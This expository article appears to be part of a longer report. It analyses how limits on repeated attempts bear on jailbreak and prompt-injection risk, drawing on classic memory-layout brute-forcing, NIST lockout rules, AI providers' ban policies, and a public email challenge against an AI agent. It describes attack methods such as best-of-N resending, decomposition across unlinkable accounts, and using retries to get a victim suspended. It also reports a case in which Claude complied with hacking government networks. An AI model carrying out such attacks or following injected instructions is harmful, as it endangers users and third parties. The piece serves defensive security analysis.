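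To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model identify the strategies in each collection and rate from 0 to 1 how well they accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. A new program rewarded for finding unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.6. These ratings support the explanation but don't prove it, because they come from a language model and cover only one set of attacks.

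The competition had a similar problem. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical successful attacks from one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These count as 63 successes but might reveal only one weakness to fix.

Finding the same strategy repeatedly may not bother an attacker, who needs only one that works, but it makes a large number of failed attempts less reassuring to a developer. Suppose one strategy never works against an agent and another works on 5% of attempts. A red team that makes 1,000 attempts with the first strategy will have no successes. If it divides the 1,000 attempts evenly among ten strategies, including the second, it has a 99.4% chance of finding the weakness. A developer who reports the number of attempts should therefore also report how many different strategies the red team tried.

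## Limits on attempts in older computer security and in deployed AI

An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts is a serious threat if the attacker can make 10,000 attempts and a minor one if they can make five. How many attempts an attacker gets depends mostly on how the target responds to a failure and on whether anyone counts the failures. People who run web servers and login pages have dealt with both issues for decades.

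### Servers that restart after a crash

Many web servers replace a process that crashes, so one bad request doesn't take the whole site down. Like a retry loop, this makes the service more reliable, but it also gives an attacker who caused the crash another try.

Operating systems load a program at a random place in memory, a defence known as address-space randomization. To take over the program through a memory bug, an attacker often has to guess that place, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

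Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested the defence on the Apache web server. The secret had 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so an attacker needed about 32,768 guesses on average. Each wrong guess crashed one worker process, and Apache started another with the same memory layout. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

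Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to solve the problem, because the secret could then have at least 40 bits and nobody could make that many guesses unnoticed. Ten years later, Bittau, Belay and colleagues showed in *Hacking Blind* (2014) that a larger secret isn't always enough. On 64-bit Linux the secret had 28 bits, which would take about 134 million guesses on average. But an attacker could guess it one piece at a time, using crashes to detect wrong guesses, and this cut the number to about 640. Complete attacks on three servers took 1,950 to 3,851 requests and 1 to 20 minutes.

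Shacham and colleagues doubted that an administrator could stop the attack by watching for crashes, since no one can diagnose it in 216 seconds. Shutting the server down automatically would stop the attack, but anyone able to cause a crash could then take the site offline. If the response comes only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and finish in about two and a half days. Blocking the attacker's network address doesn't help if the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers.

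Slowing the restarts has similar drawbacks. Bittau and colleagues discuss a 30-second delay after each crash, which would let attackers easily disrupt the server with any bug that crashes it. Their fastest attack needed fewer than 1,000 requests, so it could still finish overnight with the delay.

### Fixed secrets and fresh randomness

Because Apache kept the same layout after a crash, each wrong guess ruled out one possibility, and the attacker was certain to succeed within 65,536 guesses. Shacham and colleagues showed that choosing a new layout after each crash, so that wrong guesses rule nothing out, would only double the average number of guesses needed. The chance of success within 65,536 guesses would also drop from 100% to 63%.

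A new layout helps much more when the attacker is guessing in pieces, because each crash then destroys everything learned so far:

| Secret | Average guesses, same layout after a crash | Average guesses, new layout after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, guessed whole | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 28 bits, guessed whole | 134 million | 268 million |
| 28 bits, guessed in pieces | about 640 | no longer possible |

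Bittau and colleagues therefore recommend a new layout after every crash as the most basic protection.

A language model that samples its answers is more like the server with a new layout each time, because a prompt that was refused once may succeed when it is sent again. Entering the same wrong password again, by contrast, adds nothing to the chance of success, as a contributor to a mailing list of InCommon (2013), a login network for American universities, pointed out.

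The comparison doesn't hold for an adaptive attacker. The model's answers are random, but the model doesn't change between attempts, so its weaknesses remain. An attacker who can tell which prompts came close is in a similar position to one who guesses a secret in pieces. A server can make the guessed pieces useless by changing its memory layout, but most of what an attacker has learned about a model still applies when the model generates a new answer.

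### Limits on password guessing

A login system can count failures on each account and stop accepting guesses. The current US government rules, in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the standards agency NIST, allow at most 100 failed attempts in a row on an account. The system must then disable the password or device, and the user has to register it again. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the number of people who would need to recover their accounts. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 0.01% chance of success.

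The limit works partly because designers control how likely each guess is to succeed. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, systems must reject common passwords, using a list long enough to cover those an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit. When a system sends login codes to a user's phone, issuing a new code must not reset the count of failed attempts.

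Fingerprint and face recognition resemble language models more closely, because the same finger can fail once and pass a moment later. NIST requires that these systems accept a stranger no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and recommends that they reject the owner less than 5% of the time. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes, each further attempt must wait at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system must turn recognition off.

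With 50 independent attempts, a stranger would have about a 0.5% chance of getting in. The owner would almost never fail five times in a row. An AI provider can't easily set a limit this way, because it would need to know how often attacks succeed, and an adaptive attacker can raise that rate.

Repeated attempts can also work against people. In "authentication fatigue" attacks, the attacker repeatedly triggers login requests on the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts logins in which the user only compares two codes and taps to approve, and it recommends limiting the number of notifications. An agent that keeps asking its user to approve a blocked action may create the same risk.

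Limits can also keep honest users out of their accounts. Anyone who knows an account name can lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. To make this harder, NIST suggests tests that screen out bots, waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, and checks on signals such as the user's location. Very low limits also lock out people who forget their passwords. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user of ARIN, which manages internet addresses in North America, complained that accounts locked after five failures and cited NIST's limit of 100.

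### What AI providers document

AI companies publish their penalties for misuse but are much less specific than NIST about how many failures trigger them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The policy forbids jailbreaking without permission, using another account to evade a ban, and using several accounts to send "identical or similar inputs" that break the rules. Its list of platform abuses sets no limit on refused requests comparable to NIST's limit of 100. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as one reason for a ban.

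Copying the password rule directly would cause two problems. According to Anthropic's policy, a block doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the rules, so a strict limit on blocks would punish people whose legitimate work often sets off the safety checks. NIST also recommends clearing the count after a successful login, which makes sense because the user has just proved that they know the password. Asking a harmless question doesn't prove that a user is legitimate, so if an answer to one cleared the count, an attacker could mix harmful and harmless requests and never reach the limit.

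OpenAI asks developers who build on its models to label each request with an identifier for the end user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks that identifier after a high-confidence violation, and the developer must prevent the person from returning with a new account. If violations are repeated, the developer's whole organization can lose access. OpenAI may also revoke access temporarily when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes set thresholds. It may warn account holders first and close their accounts permanently if the problem continues.

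Providers also look for patterns across requests. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a system that scores customers partly by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. A frequency score could catch a best-of-N attack even when each wording is new, if the classifier still recognises the altered requests as harmful. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares content with known material. Matching may miss a request whose spelling changes every time.

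There is little public evidence of how well these measures limit repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to jailbreakers, how many attempts those users made, or how many came back. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but most banned users didn't appeal, so this isn't an error rate for all bans.

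In at least one serious case, the limits came too late to prevent an attack. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude at first warned a user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating an outside security company's findings.

A ban is also weak if the attacker can get a new account that looks unrelated to the old one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tested this on 91 harmful tasks, each split into innocent-looking requests. An attacker who adapted to which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. Each of the ten monitoring policies the paper tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. An attacker who resends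 one openly harmful request would be easier to catch, since each request is suspicious by itself.

Charging for attempts can limit them without identifying anyone. In November 2024, a game called Freysa invited people to pay to send messages to an agent that controlled a prize fund. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* reports that the price of a message rose to $444.36. The agent gave the money away after 482 messages from 195 people. The prize was worth about $45,000, so at the final price a message was a reasonable bet for anyone with more than a 1% chance of winning. A price deters attackers only if it is high compared with what they stand to gain, and the roughly $9 that 100 attempts cost in the best-of-N experiment would deter very few.

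### When the victim's account makes the attempts

All of these limits apply to the account that sends the request, which in a prompt injection belongs to the victim. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes identifiers as a way to trace activity to an individual end user, but here that user is the person whose agent read the hostile page. The attacker may not have an account with the provider.

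When many people's agents each read the page once, no account makes more than one attempt, so a limit of 100 failures per account would never be reached. A provider could instead look for the same planted text in many customers' requests, but an attacker who controls the website could show each visitor a different version.

If the victim's own system retries, the failures count against the victim's account, not the attacker's. A loop that makes ten attempts can turn one hostile page into ten blocked requests from an innocent user. If the provider suspends accounts for repeated blocks, an attacker could deliberately get a user suspended, much as someone can lock an owner out of an account by entering wrong passwords. If the developer hasn't given each user an identifier, the whole organization could lose access. The developer can avoid most of these repeated requests by stopping the loop at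 the first security block, even without knowing who the attacker is.

### Six thousand failed emails

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to make it reveal a secret file. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants, with about 15 lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days and that the secret never leaked. The senders posed as administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes.

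*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the total had reached about 6,000 attempts by June, still without a leak. Irarrázaval had spent $500 on the model, or about eight cents per attempt, while the attackers could send emails for almost nothing. Google's fraud detection also suspended Irarrázaval's account for three days because of the volume of messages.

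The success rate may be above zero even though all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, any rate above 0.05% would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time, so a higher rate is unlikely. This upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Even a 0.05% attack success rate could be too high for a widely used agent. If 10,000 agents each read a hostile email with that success rate, about five would follow its instructions.

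The attempts were neither independent nor alike, so the true bound is looser. Many emails came from the same people. The agent also became suspicious: at around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It started to skip emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An agent that meets one hostile email among hundreds of ordinary ones wouldn't have this warning. The bound depends heavily on which attempts count:

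| Attempts counted | Number | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every email up to June | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| One for each sender in February | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| Emails before the agent noted an exercise | 500 | 0.6% |

These figures also bound only the average success rate across emails, while an attacker cares about the most effective email. If four of the 6,000 emails each had a 50% chance of working and the rest had none, all four would still fail about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't firmly rule this out. An attacker who sent one of those four emails ten times would almost certainly succeed.

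Most of the emails were one-shot attempts, and the agent didn't reply to all of them, so the attackers had little chance to learn. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. In the Gray Swan competition, about 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 leaks. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the competitors also had different goals and more opportunity to refine their attacks.

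Willison takes the result as a sign that training has made injections much harder, which fits the low success rates in Anthropic's own tests. But Willison warns that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and still advises against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.
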